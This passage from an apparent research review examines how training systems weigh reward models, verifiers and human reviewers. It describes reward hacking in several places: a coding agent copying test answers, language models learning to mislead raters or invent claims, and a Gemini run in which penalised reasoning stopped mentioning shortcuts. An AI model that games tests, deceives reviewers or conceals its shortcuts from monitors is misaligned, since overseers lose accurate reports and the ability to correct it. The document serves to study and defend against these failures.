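To have a known standard for judging answers, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained much smaller ones on its judgments. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They used five small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, picking by the models' mean score eventually led to worse answers by the large model's standard, but the cautious rules avoided this. The final results from ensembles were up to about 75% better than those from single reward models.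 In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in answer quality, and prevented it when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model.

These 2023 results were encouraging, but random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so they were unlikely to give the five models a shared bias. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared the same three rules with a single reward model, made by training several specialised copies of parts of a network and merging them. The merged model generally led to better answers and takes less compute to run than an ensemble. But a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences scored the answers, so any bias in those preferences could also have affected the scores.

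### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared mistakes directly. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but their disagreements revealed differences that this accuracy did not. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both tasks where the researchers trained them on human preferences.

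Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked best. In one test, the summaries they chose beat the original model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models.

Eisenstein and colleagues first had to remove a source of false disagreement between reward models. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so one reward model may score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them 11 and 13. Both give the same probability that the second answer is preferred, yet the variance of their scores for each answer is 25. The researchers therefore added a training term that keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

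Even the best ensembles failed in some cases. Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviours that language models learned during training because every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly. An assistant began to put about half its answers in list form, up from 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied far more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors.

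People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models shared a bias toward lists that was absent from the human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way when answers move far from the training data.

### What averaging removes

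Afrin and Shihab worked out in August 2026 how much of this problem averaging can fix. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with two independent parts, a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance U. Then

error variance of the average = S + U / n

expected disagreement = U (n − 1) / n

Averaging judgments reduces only the part of the error that is individual to each judge, and disagreement between judges measures only that part. Suppose there are two panels of four judges, and every judge has a total error variance of 4.

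| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Similar judges | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 |

The independent judges disagree four times as much as the other panel, but their average is over three times as accurate. An arbiter that treated disagreement as a sign of unreliability would give more weight to the less accurate panel.

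Afrin and Shihab's main result applies when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors don't have unusually heavy tails, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the average score. The bound excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With two answers, it is 1.2 points for the independent judges and 2.1 for the similar ones. With 32 answers, it is 2.6 and 4.7. Generating more answers therefore raises the bound, and adding judges can't bring v below S.

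Their simulations stayed within the bound in all 120 settings, which checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about real judges. In a test with real reward models, four models from three families reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent models would have. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems and the best single judge for nine. The worst-case rule, an uncertainty penalty, and a version of inverse-variance weighting that allows for shared errors each chose a correct answer for 13. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

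Two outside measures of quality could expose the judges' shared error, if the measures' errors were independent of each other and of the judges' errors. But Afrin and Shihab had only 80 pairs of answers to the maths problems, and they would have needed about 100,000 to get a useful guarantee this way.

### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Singha's method from April 2026, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting, combines two estimates. σ(model) is the standard deviation of five estimates of an action's value, which start from different random settings and tend to disagree where the agent has little experience. σ(human) is the standard deviation of three annotators' scores. The agent divides the average value μ by a number that grows with both:

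score = μ / [1 + λ(α σ(model) + β σ(human))]

In the experiments, λ is 2 and both α and β are 0.5, so the divisor is 1 + σ(model) + σ(human). Suppose a shortcut seems to be worth 8, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 1. Its score is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. An ordinary action worth 6, with both uncertainties at 0.1, scores 6 / 1.2 = 5, so the agent chooses the ordinary action.

When values are negative, the formula raises the score of uncertain actions. Dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, so a harmful action with an uncertain value would look better than one with a certain value of −6. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. The proof that learning converges also applies to a slightly different method, which discounts the reward before the agent learns from it and assumes a fixed discount.

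Singha tested the method mainly in small grids. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each step, and earns 4 for entering a trap, although the true objective penalizes traps. The main result comes from a 10-by-10 grid with three traps. Over the last 100 episodes, the agent using the method entered traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard deep Q-learning agent, a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. Three conservative algorithms did no better than the standard agent.

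Singha also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties estimated but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Estimating uncertainty does little unless the agent acts on it, and disagreement among the value estimates helped more than disagreement among the annotators.

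But the agent seems to have avoided the traps by achieving very little. In the 10-by-10 grid, an agent that reached the goal within the 80 steps allowed would earn at least 2 points. Singha's agent averaged 1.23, even with some reward from traps, so it must have missed the goal most of the time. In the smallest grid its true return was −4.0, which equals the penalty for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between that true return and the observed return of 9.1, but the difference is 13.1.

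A bigger problem is that the annotators were programs. All three gave the true reward plus random noise, and one annotator's noise rose from a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.0 at the traps. So the annotators disagreed about traps because Singha had programmed them to. Averaging their scores would also have revealed the true reward, so an agent with annotators like these could have used the scores directly.

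Singha then added up to 30% more noise to the annotations. At that level, the method averaged 0.4 safety violations, compared with 23.4 for standard methods. This noise was random too. In Walker2d, a simulation of a walking robot, standard agents reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the physics. The new method stayed near 110, the level of a reference agent trained to walk without violent joint movements. Walker2d is a harder environment than a grid, but a similar return doesn't prove that the robot walked similarly. Singha acknowledges that real annotators have biases, get tired and change their minds, none of which the experiments capture.

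### Are wrong rewards usually uncertain?

Written as a formula, the assumption behind Singha's method is

expected size of (reward − true reward) ≤ f(σ(model), σ(human))

where f rises with both uncertainties. Taken literally, this asks for very little. If the error never exceeds 10 points, the function f = 10 + σ(model) + σ(human) satisfies it, and the reward could still be 10 points off where both uncertainties are zero. For the discount to protect the agent, f must also be close to zero when both uncertainties are. In other words, a reward that nobody doubts must be nearly right.

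That is plausible when errors come from missing data or careless rating. It fails when the value estimates all learn from the same faulty tests, as with the coding agent that copies answers from the test file. If the reviewers see only the test report and also approve, both uncertainties fall towards zero, and the agent receives almost the full reward for copying.

This gets worse as the agent repeats an action, because σ(model) shrinks with experience whether or not the reward is right. The discount is therefore strongest when an exploit is new and fades as the agent repeats it. Singha recognises that value estimates can agree on a wrong reward and relies on the annotators to keep disagreeing, as the simulated annotators always did.

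The method can also make the opposite mistake and give a low score to an unusual but correct repair, because the agent has rarely tried anything like it or because reviewers disagree about its style. This does less harm than rewarding an exploit, but it discourages the agent from finding better solutions.

### Is the estimated uncertainty accurate?

A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer 80% of the answers that it gives an 80% chance of being preferred. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the groups' gaps between predicted and actual preference rates, weighted by group size. Suppose a reward model gives 200 answers a 90% chance and people prefer 75% of them, and it gives another 100 answers a 60% chance and people prefer 60% of them. The error is (200 × 15 + 100 × 0)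 / 300 = 10 percentage points.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and Bayesian methods. The reward model's size and the model it was trained from had the largest effect, and most earlier work could have made better choices. *RewardUQ* also counts how often a reward model is confidently wrong, meaning it ranks two answers in the wrong order even though the uncertainty ranges around their scores don't overlap. These checks are useful, but they compare the model with human preferences, so a prediction that reproduces a bias people share is counted as correct.

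Ordinary training can harm calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a comparison label looks the same whether the rater was 51% or 99% sure. It recommends recording the rater's confidence and training the model to predict it, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted and recorded probabilities. It also warns that penalizing variance helps only if the variance tracks the model's lack of knowledge.

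Calibration matters most on unfamiliar answers, since training keeps pushing the agent towards them. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found on three tasks that adjusting uncertainty estimates to fit familiar data could make them worse on unfamiliar data. Improving calibration on old answers might therefore make it harder for a developer to detect trouble in new ones.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested ensembles of world models, which predict what will happen next, as the planner does in models of the brain. When the models predicted one step ahead in familiar situations, their disagreement was a good guide to error. If one prediction was among the least accurate quarter and another wasn't, the less accurate one had the higher disagreement about 80% of the time. Further ahead, disagreement ranked the errors less well. Across predictions from all steps, the number of steps ahead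 ranked errors as well as disagreement did. Neither study tested reward models, so this evidence is indirect, but it fits the explanation that Eisenstein and colleagues gave for the shared habits.

### Verifiers make mistakes too

Rerunning a test suite reveals little about how often it is wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in verifiers and other automatic rewards. They separate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, from the false negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, they shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers to

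J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

On a standard set of maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.50. The agent learns nothing when J is zero, because right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, and it learns to give wrong answers when J is below zero.

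Agents can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. The model's maths score still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. This tolerance depends on the model, and another one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Errors that an agent can trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. If an agent rarely writes that word at first, J will be close to 1 when training begins. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate, so a developer can't simply turn J into a weight.

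Tests of code can have gaps that let wrong patches pass. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests. Language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

A test suite's error rates are also easy to confuse with the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones, and an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 200 are correct. The tests accept 180 correct patches and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted patches are wrong. If 800 had been correct, under 3% of the patches accepted by the same tests would be wrong. METR's finding that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches is therefore not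 a false positive rate, and it would change as agents improve even if the tests stayed the same.

The rates can also change. One verifier that had no reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Nearly all the rates in the review come from fixed sets of answers, whereas an agent's answers change throughout training. To estimate a verifier's reliability, a developer would have to keep checking the current agent's answers by hand, including the ones the verifier accepts.

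## What happens when the arbiter is wrong?

An arbiter that weights signals by their recent prediction errors relies on predictable signals being accurate. This is reasonable for habit and planning, because both predict events in the world, such as whether food arrives. It is less reasonable in training, where an agent can make a signal more predictable just by changing its own behaviour. The arbiter is then misspecified, so its weights are wrong even when it computes them correctly.

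### How cheating makes the tests look reliable

Suppose a coding agent usually passes 60% of the tests for a task, and reviewers score its patches 0.5 on average. It then learns to copy the expected answers from the test file and passes every test. Half the reviewers read the code and score a copied patch 0.1, while the other half read only the agent's summary and score it 0.9.

The developer uses the equations from the 2014 brain model, which keep a running average of prediction errors for each signal. The training system keeps an expected score for each signal and moves the expected test score halfway towards every new result. Each test result is 1, so the expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, then 0.9, and the errors shrink from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, and soon to almost nothing. The expected reviewer score stays near 0.5, and each review differs from it by about 0.4, above or below.

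In the table, both signals start with an average error of 0.3, and the constants are the same as in the earlier worked example. The last two columns compare copying with a genuine repair that, like patch B, passes 80% of the tests and scores 0.9 with reviewers.

| Update | Error on tests | Reliability of tests | Reliability of reviewers | Weight on tests | Reward for copying | Reward for a repair |
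|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The agent learns to copy because its ordinary patches earn only 0.55, which is less than copying earns even at equal weights. It can still recover during the first eight updates, because if it happens to write a genuine repair, the repair scores higher than copying and training encourages it. From the ninth update on, the same repair scores lower than copying and training discourages it. The tests and the reviewers have not changed, only the weights that the arbiter calculates with its formula.

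Reviewers who object to the copying reduce the weight given to human judgment, because their low scores clash with the high scores of reviewers who missed it, making human judgment hard to predict. If every reviewer had caught the copying, the expected reviewer score would have dropped to 0.1 and the prediction errors would have fallen to zero. Both signals would then have had reliabilities of 1 and equal weights, and copying would have earned 0.55 against 0.85 for a repair. This arbiter therefore copes well with an exploit that everyone notices but fails when only some people notice, which is usually the case with subtle exploits.

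The tests' average error can grow as the agent's behavior changes, which makes it harder to deal with than a fixed bias. Singha measures the harm done by a faulty reward as the average gap between reward and true reward over the actions the agent takes. If tests overrate copying by 0.7 and score everything else correctly, the average gap is 0.007 when the agent copies on 1% of tasks and 0.63 when it copies on 90%. If the agent copied on only 1% of tasks at the beginning, a developer who checked the tests then would have found them nearly perfect.

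The first step in this chain is well documented, since METR and the Qwen Team both caught models cheating to pass tests. The rest follows from the equations. None of the training systems described so far sets its weights this way, so the drift has not been shown experimentally. The drift also depends on the constants: if both B's were 1 instead of 3, the weight on tests would settle at 57%, and the repair would always earn more reward than copying.

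### When raters approve of almost everything

Human judgment can become predictable for equally bad reasons. Suppose an agent learns to explain its patches so confidently that reviewers approve 95% of them, right or wrong. The tests are sound this time, but the tasks are hard, and the agent passes about half of them with no pattern the training system can predict. The average prediction error is then about 0.1 for the reviewers and 0.5 for the tests. With the same constants as before, the reviewers get 75% of the weight, and the tests lose influence only because the tasks are hard.

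The best-known experiment on misled raters is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each model's output from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes per question, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

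After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were barely more often correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

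Each story question had only two possible answers, so after the first kind of training people did worse than random guessing. The models had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the stories or invent it. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote.

People's approvals also became slightly easier to predict as they became less accurate. The precision of their approval of wrong answers in the second row, calculated with the formula from the lottery study, rises from 4.0 to 4.8. An arbiter using that formula would have given these raters more weight after training than before.

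Wen and colleagues had no reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who chose a training signal by how well it predicted those verdicts would therefore have preferred the two simple tests to a complete test suite.

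The study is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that serious bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the system cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward models did not see the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full text to both the model and the reward model in one of the story experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward.

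They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they examined the programming task less closely. Wen and colleagues replied that real reviewers often can't check long documents either, so withholding the story from the reward model was realistic.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model but much less so for the agent, which normally has access to the document it is answering questions about. The experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor its reward model has the information to get the answer right, but not that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The bugs may also explain why a method for detecting deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity did no better than chance here. If the model didn't know the right answer, its internal activity may have contained no hidden knowledge to detect.

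*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found the effect where the reward is persuasion itself. It trained two Qwen models solely on how far they shifted a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. On a test set named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, one about showing houses and one about nutrition.

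The result is clear, but we can't use the figures to estimate how often human reviewers would be fooled, because few developers reward belief change so directly and the receivers followed set profiles. The closest case in a released product is still the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, but OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so we can't isolate the effect of users' clicks.

An agent can also give people too much weight once it is working for users. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents. When the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning about bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The researchers didn't change any reward weights, so the experiment demonstrates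 misplaced trust during a task but provides little evidence about the cause.

### A signal that training taught to stay quiet

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts. This is useful as long as training doesn't penalize the model for what it writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

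Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

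If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

Google also reports a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other one. The run was small and not part of any production model, and features associated with hacking are not the same as confirmed hacks. Still, this demonstrates that a signal can stop tracking its target because training acted on it.

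Early in the run, the reasoning disclosed 89% of the shortcuts, so an arbiter would have rated it a good source. If the arbiter had kept relying on that early record, it would have continued to give the reasoning a high weight even after the reasoning began to omit more than a third of the shortcuts. The arbiter could have detected the change only if someone had kept inspecting the solutions directly.

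### Averages that are too slow or too fast

Even with regular inspections, the arbiter has to decide how much the latest ones count. In the 2014 model, the learning rate η sets this. After a source changes, the running average still reflects a share (1 − η)ⁿ of the old error level n updates later, so a small η makes the arbiter slow. A large η makes it jumpy. If single errors scatter independently with variance σ², the running average scatters with variance

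σ² η / (2 − η)

Suppose one source has an average error of 0.30 and another has 0.35, and single errors from each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how long the arbiter takes to register 90% of a change, and the chance that it ranks the worse source first at any given moment. That chance is calculated assuming the averages are roughly normally distributed.

| η | Updates to register 90% of a change | Chance of ranking the worse source first |
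|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 38% |

If the arbiter adapts slowly, an agent that discovers an exploit can practise it for hundreds of updates before the arbiter reacts. The navigation arbiter of Shan and colleagues is slower still, because it weights old and new predictions equally. An arbiter that adapts quickly is wrong about which source is better more than a third of the time, and a single flaky test or harsh reviewer can swing its weights. Changing the weights also changes the reward, so this arbiter may train the agent towards readable code in one update and fast code in the next.

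If a source's average error drifts at random from one update to the next, the best η is roughly the standard deviation of that drift divided by the standard deviation of single errors. If single errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, η should be about 0.05 when the drift's is 0.01 and about 0.2 when it is 0.04. Reviewers' and tests' average errors may drift at very different rates, so a shared η will probably suit only one of them.

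An exploit is harder to plan for than gradual drift because the tests' accuracy stays the same for weeks and then drops within a few updates. An η chosen to fit the stable weeks will be far too small for the drop. Players in the lottery seem to have handled this by also estimating how quickly the adviser was changing, which lets a person learn faster when conditions become unstable. But that estimate also comes from surprises, so if the agent's cheating makes the tests perfectly predictable, the arbiter will rate them as both reliable and stable.

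The trade-off follows from arithmetic and applies to any running average. The experiments described here did not vary an arbiter's learning rate, so it is unknown how much damage the trade-off would do in training a language model.

### Weights that protect themselves

A wrong weight may go uncorrected because it can affect which evidence the arbiter collects.

The simplest way for an arbiter's error to persist is through the budget for reviews. Suppose the reviewers deserve a reliability of 0.8, but a few unlucky cases have pushed the arbiter's estimate down to 0.4. With an η of 0.2, seven typical reviews would bring it back above 0.7. If the system requests reviews for half of all patches, collecting those seven takes 14 patches. If it requests them in proportion to the reviewers' weight, and that weight has fallen to 5%, it takes 140. If the developer saves money by no longer paying for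 reviews once the estimate is below 0.5, the estimate can't recover, because there are no new reviews to correct it.

Underrating a source is harder to correct than overrating it. The arbiter keeps using a source it overrates, so later results can expose the mistake, but it stops using a source it underrates and gets no more evidence about it. Over many projects, developers who worked this way would have discarded too many reviewers and be left with rather few overrated ones, even if early luck was equally likely to help or hurt a reviewer.

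The agent's behaviour can also keep a wrong weighting in place. Suppose reviewers prefer patches that restructure messy code, and they are right that such patches cause fewer bugs months later. If the tests have most of the weight, the agent learns to make the smallest change that passes. It stops producing restructured patches, so later bug reports can't show that the reviewers were right, even if more reviews are collected.

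A third loop arises when an agent judges its trainers against what it has learned from the reward, as in the method of Yamagata and colleagues. As the agent grows more confident in a bad habit, it treats that confidence as further evidence that any trainer who objects is unreliable.

The lottery players avoided these problems because they saw the winning card on every trial. They could check both the advice and their own experience against it, even when they had ignored one of them. A developer learns how a patch performed only if somebody used it.

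The 2014 equations offer a little protection. With both A's at 2 and both B's at 3, a source's weight never settles below about 9%, however unreliable the source looks, but raising both B's to 10 lowers that minimum to under 0.01%. Researchers chose these constants to fit people's behaviour in short games, so the protection is a by-product. It also preserves only a source's influence on the reward, which doesn't help if the developer has stopped collecting that source's judgments.

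Self-confirming weights are the least tested of these failures. The reasoning is hard to dispute, but the experiments described so far did not test whether an arbiter locks in a mistake during a real training run. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes the related claim that training a single model to be consistent with its existing answers can entrench a fault that is already common.

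In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking from a public dataset and tested for it with 24 tasks. Some tasks checked whether a model would choose a lenient grader, and others whether it would write the expected answers directly into its code. The experiment has no arbiter dividing weight between sources, so it supports the worry only by analogy.

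### Skewed arbitration in people

If the brain arbitrates by reliability, its arbiter should sometimes go wrong. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, published in *Brain* in 2024, looks for such a fault in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD often feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking, even when they know it serves no purpose. The researchers scanned 30 patients and 30 healthy people while they played a version of the 2014 coin game.

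According to the fitted model, patients gave more weight to habit than the healthy group did (p = 0.006), especially in the periods that favoured planning. In the model, this difference arose because planning was more uncertain in the patients (p = 0.009), while the uncertainty of habit was about the same in both groups. The patients' weight therefore shifted from planning to habit faster than normal, but shifted back at a normal rate.

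The scans suggested a problem in the same part of the process. In patients, a region in the right inferior frontal gyrus, close to the 2014 study's supposed arbiter, was less active in tracking the reliability of planning. This region also had a weaker restraining connection with the putamen, which is involved in habit, when planning should have taken over. Patients with a weaker connection on the right side tended to have more severe compulsions (r = −0.57).

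The researchers conclude that the arbiter fails to hold habit back. In support, they found no group differences in how the brain responded to prediction errors or represented each controller's values, so both controllers seemed intact.

That last argument has a gap, because a brain region can respond normally to each prediction error even if the person makes larger or more frequent errors. If planning really did predict less well in the patients, a healthy arbiter would also have moved weight to habit. The weaker connection is better evidence of a fault in arbitration itself, but it could be either a cause or a result of years of compulsive behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that a person who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can look habitual.

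Medication also complicates the finding, because 27 of the 30 patients were taking SSRI antidepressants. The researchers adjusted for drug doses when they related brain activity to symptoms. They suggest stimulating the connection between the two regions as a treatment, but they did not test this. They measured the shift towards habit in a moderate sample, and faulty arbitration is a plausible explanation for it.

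The patients, if the researchers are right, give too little weight to a good source, whereas the arbiter in the coding example gives too much to a bad one. Both mistakes are hard to find in an overall score. The coding agent's reward goes up as it cheats. The patients' average earnings over the whole game were not significantly lower than the healthy group's (p = 0.12), and the loss appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the periods in which planning paid best (p = 0.005).

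## What could restrain or replace a learned weight?

A developer who doesn't trust an arbiter to set the weight can limit the weight, check it from outside or do without it. Each option relies on its own assumption, and some of these assumptions are much easier to test than others.

| Method | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|
| Limits on the weight | Neither signal ever deserves nearly all the influence |
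| A threshold on one signal | That signal is low whenever the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Paired audits | Someone can assess a few cases better than either signal does |
| Joint inference | The model of how people give feedback is roughly right |
| Asking a person | The conflict is visible, and the person knows more than the signals do |

### Limits on the weight

The simplest restraint is a floor and a ceiling on each signal's weight, so that neither signal loses all its influence. In the example of the drifting arbiter, copying answers earns more than a genuine repair once the tests have more than two thirds of the weight, and the arbiter was moving towards giving them 75%. If their weight is capped at 60%, copying earns 0.80 and the repair 0.84, so training keeps favouring the repair.

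This ceiling works only because the copied patches averaged 0.5 with reviewers. If they had averaged 0.7, copying would earn 0.88 and win anyway. The developer has to choose the ceiling before knowing how convincing the exploit will be.

Capping the tests' weight also wastes information when the tests are good. If the error variance is 4 for human judgment and 0.25 for the tests, a 60% cap raises the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.73. If the tests are also biased by 3 points, the cap lowers the error from 8.21 to 3.97. The cap reduces the expected error once the bias exceeds about 1 point, so it protects against larger biases with a fairly small loss of accuracy when the tests are unbiased. It requires both signals to be on a common scale and a steady minimum of new reviews.

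### A threshold instead of a weight

In a weighted sum, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other. A constraint prevents this by requiring one signal to reach a threshold before the other counts. HERO's verifier bands have a similar effect, since no reward-model score can raise a rejected answer above an accepted one.

Suppose there is a third patch, C, alongside the two earlier ones. It passes nine of the ten tests, but reviewers give it 0.5 because it is clumsy. The goal is to pass as many tests as possible, with the constraint that reviewers must score the patch at 0.5 or more.

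| | Tests | Reviewers | 50% tests, 50% reviewers | 90% tests, 10% reviewers | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A (copies answers) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | **0.93** | Ruled out |
| Patch B (full repair) | 0.8 | 0.9 | **0.85** | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Patch C (clumsy repair) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 | **0.9** |

No weighted sum would choose C. Patch B wins below the 75% switching point and patch A above it, and at exactly 75% both beat C. C isn't necessarily the best patch, though. The constraint takes no account of how far a patch clears the threshold, so one more passed test outweighs a large gain in the reviewers' opinion, even if that test checks for a misspelled error message. Constraints work better for signals with a meaningful minimum, such as "does no harm", than for signals where more is always better.

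Developers already train language models this way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, in which one model learns to score helpfulness from people's comparisons and another learns to score harmfulness. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. A limit on an average can still allow many bad cases. If reviewers give copied patches 0.3 and repairs 0.9, an agent could copy on two thirds of its tasks and still average 0.5. Some later methods therefore constrain the whole distribution of harm.

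Training often enforces a constraint by adding a multiple, λ, of the constrained signal to the reward, and raising λ while the constraint is violated. This Lagrangian method brings back a learned weight, although one that responds to violations instead of prediction errors. At any fixed λ it is a weighted sum, so it could not pick patch C. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only past the threshold. For a single patch, the same idea gives

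score = tests − λ max(0, 0.5 − reviewers)

With λ = 1, patch A scores 0.8 and C scores 0.9. With λ = 0.25, A scores 0.95 and ranks first, so the penalty must outweigh anything the agent could gain by violating the constraint.

The threshold also has to be chosen. When Tao and colleagues raised their reward model's threshold for accepting a maths answer from 1 to 7, it accepted fewer wrong answers (18.1% of them, down from 46.4%), but it also accepted fewer right ones (62.4%, down from 91.7%).

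Constraints can also stop training from optimizing a signal too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes Constrained PPO, which raises a reward model's score only until higher scores stop meaning better answers. To find that point, the researchers first train an agent on the reward model alone and plot the reward model's scores against those of a more trusted model, which a developer without a trusted standard can't do.

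### Scoring the same episodes both ways

In a paired audit, the developer collects both a human judgment and a measured reward for the same episodes (complete attempts at a task). If their errors are independent, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average gap over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.21, so a bias of 1 point would be easy to detect.

Biases that affect only some kinds of behaviour take more work to measure. The developer could audit 50 episodes in which the agent opened the test file and 50 in which it didn't, and compare the average gaps. The difference between those averages has a standard error of about 0.41, and reducing it to 0.21 takes 400 episodes in total.

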